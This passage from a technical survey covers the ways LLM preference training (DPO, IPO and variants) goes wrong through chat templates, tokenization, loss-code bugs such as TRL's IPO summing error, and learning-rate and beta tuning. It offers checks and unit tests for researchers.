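Researchers can check for these failures by first printing one training example with its loss mask and confirming that the end-of-turn marker counts towards the loss. They can then generate a few hundred answers to short questions and count how many reach the token limit. If many do, they can check which token the model gives the highest probability at the end of a finished answer, and whether the generation settings list that token as a stop token.

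Padding can also change the model's output directly. In Hugging Face's *Bug Report*, a user put seven padding tokens in front of a Gemma 4 prompt that contained an image. The next-token scores (logits) changed by up to 40, compared with about 0.5 from ordinary rounding, and the most likely first token became an audio marker. Comparing the logits for the same prompt run alone and in a padded batch exposes this kind of error.

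### Different templates in training and evaluation

Hugging Face said in a 2023 post that formatting text differently than in training usually causes severe degradation. Some later reports agree. In initial experiments for *The Future of Facts* (2026), instruction-tuned models became much worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on plain sentences without a chat template. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. Neither report gives the size of the loss.

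Applying a model's own chat template can lower its benchmark accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), doing so reduced mathematics accuracy for all six models tested, with 200 questions per model and the same prompt content. Earlier code for the same task had applied a template to three models but not to a fourth, so the choice can vary even within one study.

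*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) compares prompt formats from two reinforcement-learning methods, TTRL and DAPO, in both training and evaluation. Models were generally more accurate when evaluated with the TTRL format, whichever format they had trained with, and using the same format for training and evaluation did not consistently help. Models trained with the DAPO format wrote shorter answers under both evaluation formats, but their accuracy under the TTRL format was comparable to that of the other models.

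In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with several formats and then gave it prompts split into single characters. With the normal template, 78.6% of the words it wrote were in a list of common English words. When the researchers joined the instruction and response with no formatting, the share fell to 7.0%. Replacing the template with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels did not cause this collapse, so the model needed some clear boundary between the instruction and the response, but not a particular set of special tokens. Because the prompts were split so unusually, the collapse is weak evidence of how such a model would handle ordinary prompts.

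*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a French and English model, reports that some instruction-tuned models occasionally do better without a chat template. It therefore evaluates every model with and without one on each task and reports the higher score. This avoids penalizing a model for its format but inflates the results. If both formats are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher score is on average 0.56 points too high. A comparison of training methods should fix one format in advance or report both. If a new method beats DPO under only one format, the claim should name that format.

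The template may also differ in less visible ways. Phi-4's original template opened an assistant turn at the end of every conversation, even when the caller had not requested a generation prompt, so rendered training examples ended with an empty turn. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before an answer without reasoning, but only in the last assistant turn, so the same turn produces different tokens depending on its position in the conversation.

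Some faults appear only in longer conversations. A Hugging Face user traced failures of a Gemma 4 model to a template that inserted earlier reasoning back into the conversation. The model failed on 4 of 12 seeds with the original template and on none after the user disabled that step, though twelve seeds is a small sample. Single-turn scores did not change, so a single-turn benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 would not have revealed the fault.

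The most direct check is to pass one conversation with a system message and at least two user turns through both the training code and the evaluation server, then compare the two lists of token IDs.

### Special tokens that were never trained

A chat template can contain tokens that are in the model's vocabulary but never occurred in its training. Han reports that in Llama 3's base model, the header and end-of-turn tokens are untrained and some of their embedding vectors are zero. These tokens are trained only in the instruction-tuned version, so training the base model with that version's template can produce NaN (not-a-number) gradients, which break the run.

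Copying a template to a different model creates a similar situation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a helper function that copies the template, adds any missing tokens, enlarges the embedding table and synchronizes the EOS setting. The model can then process the new template, but it still needs training to learn what the new tokens mean.

Han recommends training the embeddings and the output layer, or setting each untrained embedding to the average of the trained ones. Averaging only provides a reasonable starting value. LoRA freezes the original weights, so the embeddings stay at that value unless the researcher explicitly includes them in training. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning from a base model could therefore partly measure which method learned the template.

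Researchers can check for untrained special tokens before training by listing every special token in a rendered example and comparing the norm of its embedding vector with those of ordinary tokens. A norm of zero, or the same vector for several tokens, suggests that they are untrained. Untrained tokens are still fine for padding. Microsoft's staff explain that Phi-4's unused tokens exist only to round up the vocabulary size, so one of them could safely become the padding token.

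### Prompt and response tokenized separately

Training code often tokenizes the prompt and response separately, then joins the results, to track where the response starts. This may not give the same IDs as tokenizing the whole string. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example with a Mistral-based model. The word "Ok", a newline and a turn-opening marker become 6504, 13 and 32001 when the code tokenizes the marker separately, but only 6504 and 32001 when it tokenizes them as one string. The second sequence has no newline token, although the two strings look identical before tokenization. A model trained with the first sequence and served with the second gets a slightly different prompt from the one it was trained on.

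A related error can give the two responses in a preference pair different prompt tokens. Many tokenizers encode two consecutive newlines as a single token. If the prompt ends with a newline and only the rejected response begins with one, tokenizing each full string merges the prompt's final newline with the response's first in the rejected sequence but leaves it separate in the chosen one. Code that counts the prompt's tokens and treats everything after them as the response will then also omit the rejected response's first newline from its log-probability.

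Spaces cause similar trouble because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a DPO example with the prompt "The sky is" and the response " blue.", which keeps the space in the response. Moving the space to the end of the prompt would make the prompt end in a partial token. Zheng and colleagues note that models give unexpectedly low probability to the right continuation in such cases.

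One odd token in a prompt will rarely affect a model's understanding much. When Zheng and colleagues split every prompt at random into valid but unusual tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 73.1%. But tokenization can matter a great deal for particular tasks. Grouping digits from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, without any training. Arithmetic comparisons between models should therefore use identically tokenized questions.

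For preference data, researchers can check tokenization by encoding each prompt alone and then with each of its two responses. The prompt's token IDs should be the exact beginning of both longer lists. Counting the pairs that fail this test shows whether the problem is worth fixing or whether the researcher can drop those pairs.

### Text decoded and tokenized again

In reinforcement learning, the model samples tokens and the trainer updates their probabilities based on a reward. If the code stores the answer as text and tokenizes it again for the update, the tokens may change. For example, the model may have written "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits it into "HAV" and "ING". vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives this example and explains that the trainer then optimizes tokens the model never sampled, which can make training unstable.

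The risk is greater for agents that call tools, because their code converts each tool call into structured data and later back into text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a conversion that adds a space after every comma and colon. In Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), the value "false" comes back as "False". Templates may also delete earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives.

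These changes increase training compute as well as reducing accuracy. A trainer can process a whole conversation as one sequence if each turn extends the previous tokens exactly, but it has to process the earlier turns again whenever the sequence breaks. Prime Intellect calculates that if the sequence breaks at every turn, five turns of equal length need $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ turn-lengths of work instead of 5.

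Everyone who has written about the problem recommends keeping the sampled token IDs instead of retokenizing the model's output. vLLM can return these IDs in version 0.10.2 and later. Methods differ more for adding the tokens between the model's turns, such as a tool's result. Prime Intellect writes separate code for each model family because it thinks official templates are often wrong. Hugging Face renders a dummy conversation with and without the tool result and appends the difference. This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, as it did for 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face tested. Qwen3 failed because its empty reasoning block disappears when the turn is no longer the last, which a one-line change to the template fixed.

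That pass rate applies only to tool results. LMSYS notes that some agent programs also insert user messages in the middle of a task, which makes the default Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates drop earlier reasoning. The simpler method also omits a newline from the training sequence in Hugging Face's own Qwen 2.5 example. The model stops at the end-of-turn marker, but the template puts a newline after it. The dummy conversation already contains that newline, so the difference begins with the next turn-opening marker. LMSYS adds the newline back for Qwen3. The Laguna report warns about small mismatches like this, so the per-model checks are worth having even with the simpler method.

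After each run, LMSYS compares the stored token sequence with a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. The special tokens must match exactly, but the text between them must match only after decoding, so harmless differences in how a word is split into tokens don't count as mismatches. Mismatches within the model's own answers are sometimes unavoidable, but any others indicate a bug. Laguna's developers instead made their production template insert the sampled tokens unchanged, and they check after every generation step that the rendered text equals the stored text.

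DPO on sampled responses is less affected by changes in tokenization, since it doesn't need to update the exact tokens the model sampled. But storing responses only as text loses how each one ended. If a response stopped at the token limit, the template will add an end-of-turn marker that the model never wrote, which makes the truncated response look complete. Saving each response's stop reason makes these cases easy to remove.

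### Tokenizers and templates that change after release

The files that control formatting can change while the model's weights and name stay the same. RLHFlow's developers say that Llama 3's official tokenizer changed twice after they finished their project. Phi-4's EOS setting changed in January 2025. In a 2026 Google forum thread, *Gemma models break mid-chat*, a user whose Gemma 4 model kept stopping was told that the chat template had changed a week earlier. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint a month apart may therefore use different prompts.

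Chat templates can also vary between inference programs. vLLM's developers say it includes several templates that work with the same Llama model, while Hugging Face provides one. Many models also have two implementations of their tokenizer, called slow and fast, which should give identical results but sometimes don't. A user who fine-tuned the multilingual model TildeOpen 30B reports on Hugging Face that a null-byte token kept appearing between almost every pair of tokens, and traced the problem to training with the fast tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) presents version 5 of the Transformers library, which redesigned its tokenizers around a single fast backend. Upgrading could therefore change the token IDs for a model trained with the slow version.

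A small regression test catches all these changes. Before the first run, researchers can save the token IDs of about 20 fixed conversations, including some with several turns, leading newlines, code, long numbers and text in other scripts. They can then format and tokenize the same conversations again after every upgrade and on every machine that trains or evaluates a model. If any ID differs, they should find the cause before comparing new scores with old ones.

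Researchers should record the revision of the tokenizer files, a hash of the template, the library and inference-program versions, and the stop tokens with each score. If someone else trained a baseline, researchers should use the tokenizer and template from that model's release and rerun the evaluation behind one published score before relying on the baseline.

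## Checking the loss function and the training code

Two runs with identical token IDs can still differ because the code computes the wrong loss. An error that affects only one method looks like a weakness of that method. This happened to IPO when Hugging Face's TRL library implemented the IPO loss incorrectly.

### The IPO error in TRL

In January 2024, Hugging Face staff published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO. According to the instructions for its code, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, at one fixed learning rate. They tested each loss on both models with ten beta values from 0.01 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs. IPO did poorly at first. The staff then consulted IPO's inventors and found that TRL summed the token log-probabilities of each response instead of averaging them. After they fixed the code and repeated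 the runs, IPO matched DPO and beat KTO.

The new ranking is weak evidence. Its scores came from MT-Bench, which Meng and colleagues found too coarse to separate methods, and Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) notes that IPO did well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes.

The target margin in IPO's loss, $1/(2\beta)$, determines the size of the error. The table shows what this target means for 200-token responses.

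| Beta | Target margin | Nats per token if summed | Nats per token if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.0028 | 0.56 |

At a beta of 0.1, the faulty summed loss pulled the margin back once it passed 5 nats for the whole response. DPO with the same beta keeps widening the margin until about 40 nats, so the IPO model stayed much closer to its starting checkpoint. Tuning could not have fixed this, because the ranges in the last two columns do not overlap. The summed loss would have needed a beta of 0.0005 to match the averaged loss at a beta of 0.1.

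Averaging carries the opposite risk, since 5 nats per token is a very large change. One user trained *zephyr-7b-gemma-ipo* with IPO and published its evaluation metrics. The model ranked 80% of pairs correctly, but its log-probabilities averaged −11.4 for chosen responses and −15.4 for rejected ones. These are almost certainly per-token figures, because the log-probability of a whole response is usually in the negative hundreds. The logged rewards fit a beta of 0.05, which means a target of 10 nats per token. If that beta is right, training lowered the chosen responses from about −1.5 to −11.4 per token, close to the −12.5 expected from picking tokens uniformly at random from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000.

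An older version of *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual page for TRL's DPO code, says that a rising reward margin indicates better responses. In this run, the margin rose from zero while good answers became almost as unlikely as random text. Researchers should therefore watch the log-probability of the chosen responses as well as the margin.

IPO may not need to average log-probabilities over tokens, despite the correction. Its published formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, which means summing over tokens, and Li gives the same formula with a beta of 0.1. In Li's comparison of 20 variants, the mean GSM8K score was 52.4% for IPO and 49.8% for DPO. If Li's code follows the printed formula, summing did no visible harm on short mathematical answers. A paper that reports IPO results should state whether it sums or averages, because beta is hard to interpret without knowing this.

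### Where the error was and how code spreads

The line of code that computes IPO's loss was correct. The study notes *DPO* reproduce it from TRL as `(logits - 1 / (2 * self.beta)) ** 2`, which works for both the original and corrected versions. The error was one step earlier, where the code turns token log-probabilities into one number per response. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* does this by multiplying the token log-probabilities by a mask that keeps only the response and then summing them. IPO's corrected version also divides the sum by the number of response tokens, and this missing division was the only error.

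A test of the loss function alone would therefore have passed. The DPO loss in PyTorch's torchtune library, which has an IPO option, takes precomputed log-probabilities as inputs, so other code determines whether they are sums or averages. PyTorch based this function on one fixed revision of TRL, and Cerebras also adapted its DPO loss from TRL. Later corrections to TRL do not reach these copies automatically.

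Released versions of a library can also lag behind its development version. In March 2024, Argilla still told readers to install TRL's development version for IPO because of "a discrepancy". An IPO result from that period is hard to interpret without knowing the exact TRL version.

### Gradient accumulation

When a batch doesn't fit in GPU memory, training code splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch together. In October 2024, Han and colleagues at Unsloth reported that common training code implemented gradient accumulation incorrectly for SFT.

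The SFT loss is an average over response tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 3.0. The correct loss is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.0 + 90 \times 3.0}{100} = 2.8$$

The faulty code averaged the two means and got 2.0. Each of the 100 tokens should have a weight of 1/100, but the code gave 1/20 to those in the small micro-batch and 1/180 to those in the large one, so a token in the small micro-batch counted nine times as much.

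The error affected Hugging Face's Trainer and the many libraries built on it, including TRL. Hugging Face fixed it by counting the tokens in all the micro-batches, then dividing the summed token losses by that count. The same problem arises when each of several GPUs averages the loss over its own tokens. TRL now averages across devices by default, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* likewise uses a token count for the whole batch.

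Ordinary DPO largely avoids the error because it computes one loss per pair and averages over pairs. If every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the average of the means is correct whatever the lengths of the responses. But the SFT checkpoint that DPO starts from may have come from a faulty trainer. The error can also affect losses that include a token-averaged SFT term, as in some implementations of ORPO. In a comparison between such a method and DPO, the error could therefore affect only that method's training.

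The error's effect depends on how much the token counts vary. The error disappears when the counts are equal, so a test on examples of equal length will not reveal it.

### Truncated responses

The length limit that cuts off the ends of responses is often a default that the researcher never set. In the current version of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the *DPO Trainer* limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start of a longer sequence. EasyDeL, another training library, defaults to 512 tokens, split evenly between prompt and response. UltraFeedback's responses average 305 tokens, so a response of average length would lose its last 49 tokens under EasyDeL's defaults but would usually remain whole under TRL's. Two researchers who both report "DPO on UltraFeedback with default settings" may therefore have trained on different text.

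TRL also has an older truncation mode that keeps the end of the sequence, but Hugging Face plans to remove it in version 2.0. That mode preserves the response but can cut off the system message and the start of the question. Neither mode is a safe substitute for a length limit high enough to fit the whole sequence.

Changing the length limit may have no effect if a researcher has written a custom collator, the function that assembles examples into a batch. The custom collator has to truncate the sequences itself, because TRL does not shorten them afterwards. The reliable way to check for truncation is to count how many chosen and rejected responses lack their end-of-turn marker in the batches that reach the model.

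### Dropout, precision and the wrong reference

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training to reduce overfitting. In DPO it also adds noise to the log-ratios, because the trained and reference models assign different probabilities to the same response even when their weights are identical. TRL and EasyDeL turn dropout off by default, but custom code may leave it on.

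The loss at the first training step can show whether dropout is active. Without dropout, every pair should start with a DPO loss of 0.693. If dropout adds normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 nats to the margin, the average loss at a beta of 0.1 is about 0.81. Zero-mean noise can only raise the average because the DPO loss is convex. This check misses dropout inside a LoRA adapter because the adapter's output normally starts at zero, so the noise appears only after the first update.

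The trained model and the reference model can have different precisions even when the researcher's code doesn't set one. When a user gives TRL a model's name, TRL loads the weights in float32, a 32-bit number format. The ordinary loading function in Transformers uses the format in the model's configuration, often the 16-bit format bfloat16. A researcher who lets TRL load the trained model but loads the reference separately may therefore compare models in two formats.

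Small rounding differences matter little if they cancel over a response, but adding up log-probabilities in bfloat16 does more harm. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so a sum that changes from −300.0 to −300.8 is still stored as −300. NVIDIA's code avoids this by converting the model's outputs to float32 before computing log-probabilities.

Storing the weights in bfloat16 can also prevent learning. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam changes a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$ per step, and rounding erases that change unless the optimizer keeps a float32 copy of the weights. Without that copy, a search over learning rates would favor high rates because of rounding, regardless of the method.

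The user report *TRL/Original DPO* shows why such differences are hard to diagnose afterwards. It found that the original DPO code in float32 did much better than TRL with LoRA and bfloat16. The two setups differed in code, precision and the set of trainable weights, so the result cannot show that TRL caused the gap.

Adapters can also lead to the wrong reference model. In one set-up from the older Hugging Face manual, TRL switches off the adapter to compute the reference log-probabilities. This works if the user first merges the SFT adapter into the base model and then adds a new adapter for DPO. If the user continues training the SFT adapter instead, switching it off makes the base model the reference. Hugging Face's alternative is to load the SFT adapter twice and train only one copy.

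### One name for different settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues warn about a naming clash involving ORPO. Raising beta in DPO keeps the model closer to its reference. In code that uses "beta" for ORPO's weight $\lambda$, raising it strengthens the preference term relative to SFT, which can have the opposite effect.

The same hyperparameter name can also have different meanings within one library. In TRL, beta sets the strength of the preference signal for DPO. For the hinge loss, a variant that stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough, beta is the reciprocal of that margin. A recipe for a reinforcement-learning method in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* sets beta to 0 to remove the KL penalty, but with a beta of 0, DPO would have a constant loss and learn nothing.

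| Name in the code | Possible meanings | Result of confusing them |
|---|---|---|
| `beta` | Scale of DPO's margin; IPO's $\tau$; ORPO's $\lambda$; weight of a KL penalty | A copied value can be wrong by orders of magnitude |
| `label_smoothing` | Share of flipped labels in Robust DPO, typically 0.1; a small constant in EXO, typically 0.001 | EXO gets a value 100 times too large |
| `aot_pair` | Unpaired data, in older TRL versions | The name suggests the wrong dataset type; TRL now uses `aot_unpaired` |
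| `sigmoid_norm` | Length-normalized DPO | Users may take it for SimPO |

The last case is easy to get wrong because Hugging Face credits the SimPO paper for `sigmoid_norm`. But TRL lists `sigmoid_norm` among the losses that compare the trained model with a reference model, which SimPO doesn't use. In March 2026, BrownianNotion proposed adding length-normalized DPO, the loss used for Tulu 3, to TRL's DPO trainer. TRL's default beta is 0.1 for every loss, but length-normalized DPO usually needs 1.0 to 3.5, so changing only the loss name produces a badly tuned run.

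A setting's effect can also change between versions. TRL's older code applied `label_smoothing` to ordinary DPO, but Hugging Face now lists the option only for Robust DPO and EXO. A script written for a noise-robust baseline may therefore run without smoothing after an upgrade.

Recommended values also spread with copied code. PyTorch and Cerebras both give 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for DPO's beta, but the best values Gorbatovski and colleagues found on Llama 8B and Mistral 7B were far below that. A paper should print the formula for each loss with the actual settings filled in, so readers don't have to guess what an option does.

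### Unit tests for a preference loss

Lambert writes the DPO loss in four lines of code, so a researcher can check it by hand. With a margin of 10 and a beta of 0.1, the loss should be 0.313. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses should give a margin of −10 and a loss of 1.313. This test needs fixed numbers or two different models, because with identical models the margin is 0 in both orders and a sign error would go unnoticed.

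The other tests should use the full training code, including truncation and masking, on a few pairs of very different lengths.

| Test | Expected result | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Use identical trained and reference models | Each pair has a margin of 0 and a DPO loss of 0.693 | Wrong reference, active dropout, different precision or input tokens |
| Swap chosen and rejected responses | The margin changes sign but keeps its size | Wrong sign, or different masking for the two responses |
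| Process eight pairs as one batch, two micro-batches and eight | The gradient stays the same, apart from rounding | Wrong averaging, or padding that affects the loss |
| Double a response's length at a fixed log-ratio per token | A summed log-ratio doubles; an averaged one stays the same | A sum in place of an average, or the reverse |

The batch test should run in float32 with dropout off, because otherwise harmless noise can hide an error or look like one. If the first logged loss is a multiple of 0.693, such as 5.545 with eight micro-batches, the code has probably added the micro-batch losses without dividing by the number of micro-batches. Checking the gradient then shows whether the mistake affects training or only the log.

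Only the length test would have caught the IPO error. The first-step test would have missed it because the log-ratios all start at zero, so at a beta of 0.1, IPO's loss starts at $(0-5)^2 = 25$ whether the code sums or averages them.

Knowing the starting value also helps to interpret a training log. Li describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. But if Cal-DPO used a beta of 0.1, as Li reports for several other methods, its two squared terms alone start at $25 + 25 = 50$, and a final loss of 10 to 45 would be an improvement. SPPO, another variant with two squared terms, ended at 84, which suggests divergence if it used the same beta. Both methods still scored higher than DPO on GSM8K, so an unusual loss is a reason to inspect a run but not proof that the model is bad.

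Exact ties between final scores are also worth checking. SFT and DPO both scored 33.97% in Li's first set of runs at 0.5 billion parameters, and SimPO scored 6.90% at 3 billion with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Ties can happen by chance, but they also occur when an evaluation script loads the same checkpoint twice. Comparing hashes of the loaded model files shows whether this happened.

When a new method comes with its own training code, researchers can pass the same 16 pairs through that code and the baseline's code before training. They should compare the token IDs first, then each response's log-probability, the loss and the gradient, and start looking for an error at the first quantity that differs. If they find and fix an error, they need to tune the affected method again, since its best beta may have changed as much as IPO's did.

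## Tuning the learning rate and beta

A DPO run with correct code and clean data can still leave a model worse than its SFT checkpoint if the learning rate or beta is wrong. The two settings interact because both affect how far training moves the model.

### How beta affects the size of an update

The weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ that DPO's gradient gives a pair with margin $m$ follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$:

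$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\big(-\log\sigma(\beta m)\big) = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Beta appears twice in this weight. The beta in front scales the gradient of every pair, and the beta inside the sigmoid sets how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin grows.

| Margin (nats) | Weight at beta 0.1 | Share of starting weight | Weight at beta 0.01 | Share of starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
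| 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 0.0050 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 54% | 0.0048 | 95% |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 4% | 0.0040 | 80% |

At a margin of 10 nats, the pair has over five times more weight with a beta of 0.1 than with 0.01. But with 0.1 it is much closer to saturation and has already lost almost half of its starting weight. Above a margin of about 31 nats, the smaller beta gives the pair more weight.

This is why descriptions of beta can contradict each other. *SP²DPO* (2026) says that a larger beta enforces stronger updates and a smaller one keeps the model closer to the reference, while the usual account is the reverse. The *SP²DPO* description fits the start of training, and the usual one fits a run long enough for pairs to saturate.

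The optimizer determines which effect matters more. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update is the gradient times the learning rate, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first update ten times smaller, and a learning rate ten times higher restores its size. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the factor in front of the sigmoid mostly cancels and both betas produce first steps of similar size. Because the beta inside the sigmoid does not cancel, the pairs soon lose most of their influence at 0.1 but keep moving the model in the same direction at 0.01. A learning rate that is safe with the larger beta can therefore move the model too far with the smaller one.

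*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured the first effect by training Qwen3 4B with SGD at a single learning rate, with five seeds per beta. The initial gradient was proportional to beta to within 2% over a 20-fold range. The final KL divergence from the reference model was largest at an intermediate beta. It was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, and the model hardly moved at the smallest betas.

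Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its weight falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives a final margin of

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

This margin is zero at $\beta = 2\tau$ and largest near $\beta = 4.6\tau$. The fitted tolerance was about 0.0006, so betas below 0.0012 should have almost no effect. With Adam, Kruzhilov saw the same failure only at very small betas, so most researchers will not encounter it in the usual range of betas.

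Sweeping beta at a fixed learning rate can make DPO look more fragile than it is. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a new way to weight tokens, trains both its method and DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. DPO does best at a beta of about 0.02 and deteriorates sharply below that, while GAW-PO keeps improving down to 0.002 and beats DPO's best score. But Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used learning rates of at most $10^{-6}$, found that DPO did best at betas of 0.003 and 0.005. DPO's collapse at $10^{-5}$ may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to small betas. The sweep supports the claim that GAW-PO is more robust at that rate, but showing that it beats tuned DPO would require testing lower rates as well.

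### How much the settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of these two settings, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They ran SFT on five Qwen3 base models (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), then trained them with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs made for Olmo 3. They tested every size on the same grid of three learning rates (1, 2 and $4\times10^{-6}$) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added configurations in promising regions, for a total of 10 to 18 per size. They repeated the shared grid on three Llama models, and on the Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback as the preference data.

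The study evaluated each model on eleven benchmarks: four chat benchmarks scored by a language-model judge, and seven static benchmarks, such as GSM8K, with fixed answers or automatic checks. Training and evaluation took 11,849 GPU-hours, 29% of them for evaluation.

One chat benchmark used Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. At 4B, the best and worst of 16 configurations differed by about 295 points, so the best would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points. If that gain is for the best configuration, the worst one scored about 119 points below the SFT checkpoint and would lose to it about two times in three.

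Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so some of the 295-point gap is noise, but probably not most of it. The best and worst of 16 equally good configurations would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so for noise alone to produce a gap this large, its standard deviation would have to be more than 80 Elo points.

### Validation loss and other signals

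Choosing settings by the loss on held-out preference pairs requires no text generation or judge, but it can miss large differences between the resulting models. The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product, so a beta of 0.01 with a margin of 20 has the same loss as a beta of 0.02 with a margin of 10. Kruzhilov demonstrated this on UltraFeedback, using SGD and two configurations with the same product of learning rate and beta. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

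To make losses comparable, Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by beta and subtracts a constant, which does not change where its minimum lies. This makes the training log easier to read, but Kruzhilov does not claim that it produces better models than retuned DPO.

Comparing only runs with the same beta also removes the problem, but Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss was still unreliable. The table shows the rank correlation between each of four signals and the final ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

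| Signal | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, all configurations | −0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Validation loss, within each beta | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Share of training pairs ranked correctly, within each beta | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
| Benchmark scores after about 30% of training | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

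Mahadik and colleagues also measured regret, which is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. A random choice would average about 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

Validation loss was a better guide to static benchmarks in an earlier search by the same researchers, which covered higher learning rates and started from SFT checkpoints trained with a different loss. The average rank correlation was 0.67 for static benchmarks but only 0.16 for chat. At 1.7B, the learning rate with the lowest validation loss, $4.7\times10^{-5}$, ranked 16th of 18 on chat.

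Accuracy on held-out pairs avoids the scaling problem, since multiplying a margin by beta does not change its sign, but it can also be misleading. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used preference pairs to give models a particular bias. Raising beta from 0.04 to 0.16 improved both held-out accuracy and the transfer of the bias, but raising it further to 0.64 improved accuracy while weakening the transfer.

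### Chat and static benchmarks prefer different settings

Benchmark scores from partly trained models were the most consistent of the four signals, but researchers still have to choose which benchmarks to use. The table gives the best learning rate and beta that Mahadik and colleagues found for each group. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the tested range.

| Model size | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | All eleven |
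|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $8\times10^{-6}$*, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$*, 0.01 | $8\times10^{-6}$*, 0.01 |
| 4B | $4\times10^{-7}$*, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 8B | $4\times10^{-7}$*, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$*, 0.01 | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 14B | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$*, 0.02 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 |

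For models with 4B parameters or more, the best learning rates for the static benchmarks were five to ten times higher than those for the chat benchmarks. A paper that tunes on one group and reports results on the other can therefore badly understate a method's performance. If this happens only to the baseline, the new method gains an advantage.

The chat benchmarks mostly ranked the configurations similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. For the static benchmarks, the averages ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. Low correlations are expected when benchmarks test different abilities, but they make a single static benchmark a poor basis for choosing settings.

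A single chat benchmark can also disagree with the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the chat benchmarks ranked the nine configurations almost identically, while AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is its scoring, which derives a preference from the probabilities of one token, but they did not test this. Many DPO papers tune on AlpacaEval 2 alone, so adding a second chat benchmark is a worthwhile precaution.

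The choice of judge mattered less. At 1.7B and above, two judge models from different developers produced similar overall chat rankings (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart.

### Moving settings to another model or dataset

Researchers often tune on a small model and copy the result to a larger one. In this study, that would have failed when moving from 1.7B to 4B. The chat rankings of the nine shared configurations correlated positively between the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but negatively for every pair across the two groups. With only nine configurations, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single value.

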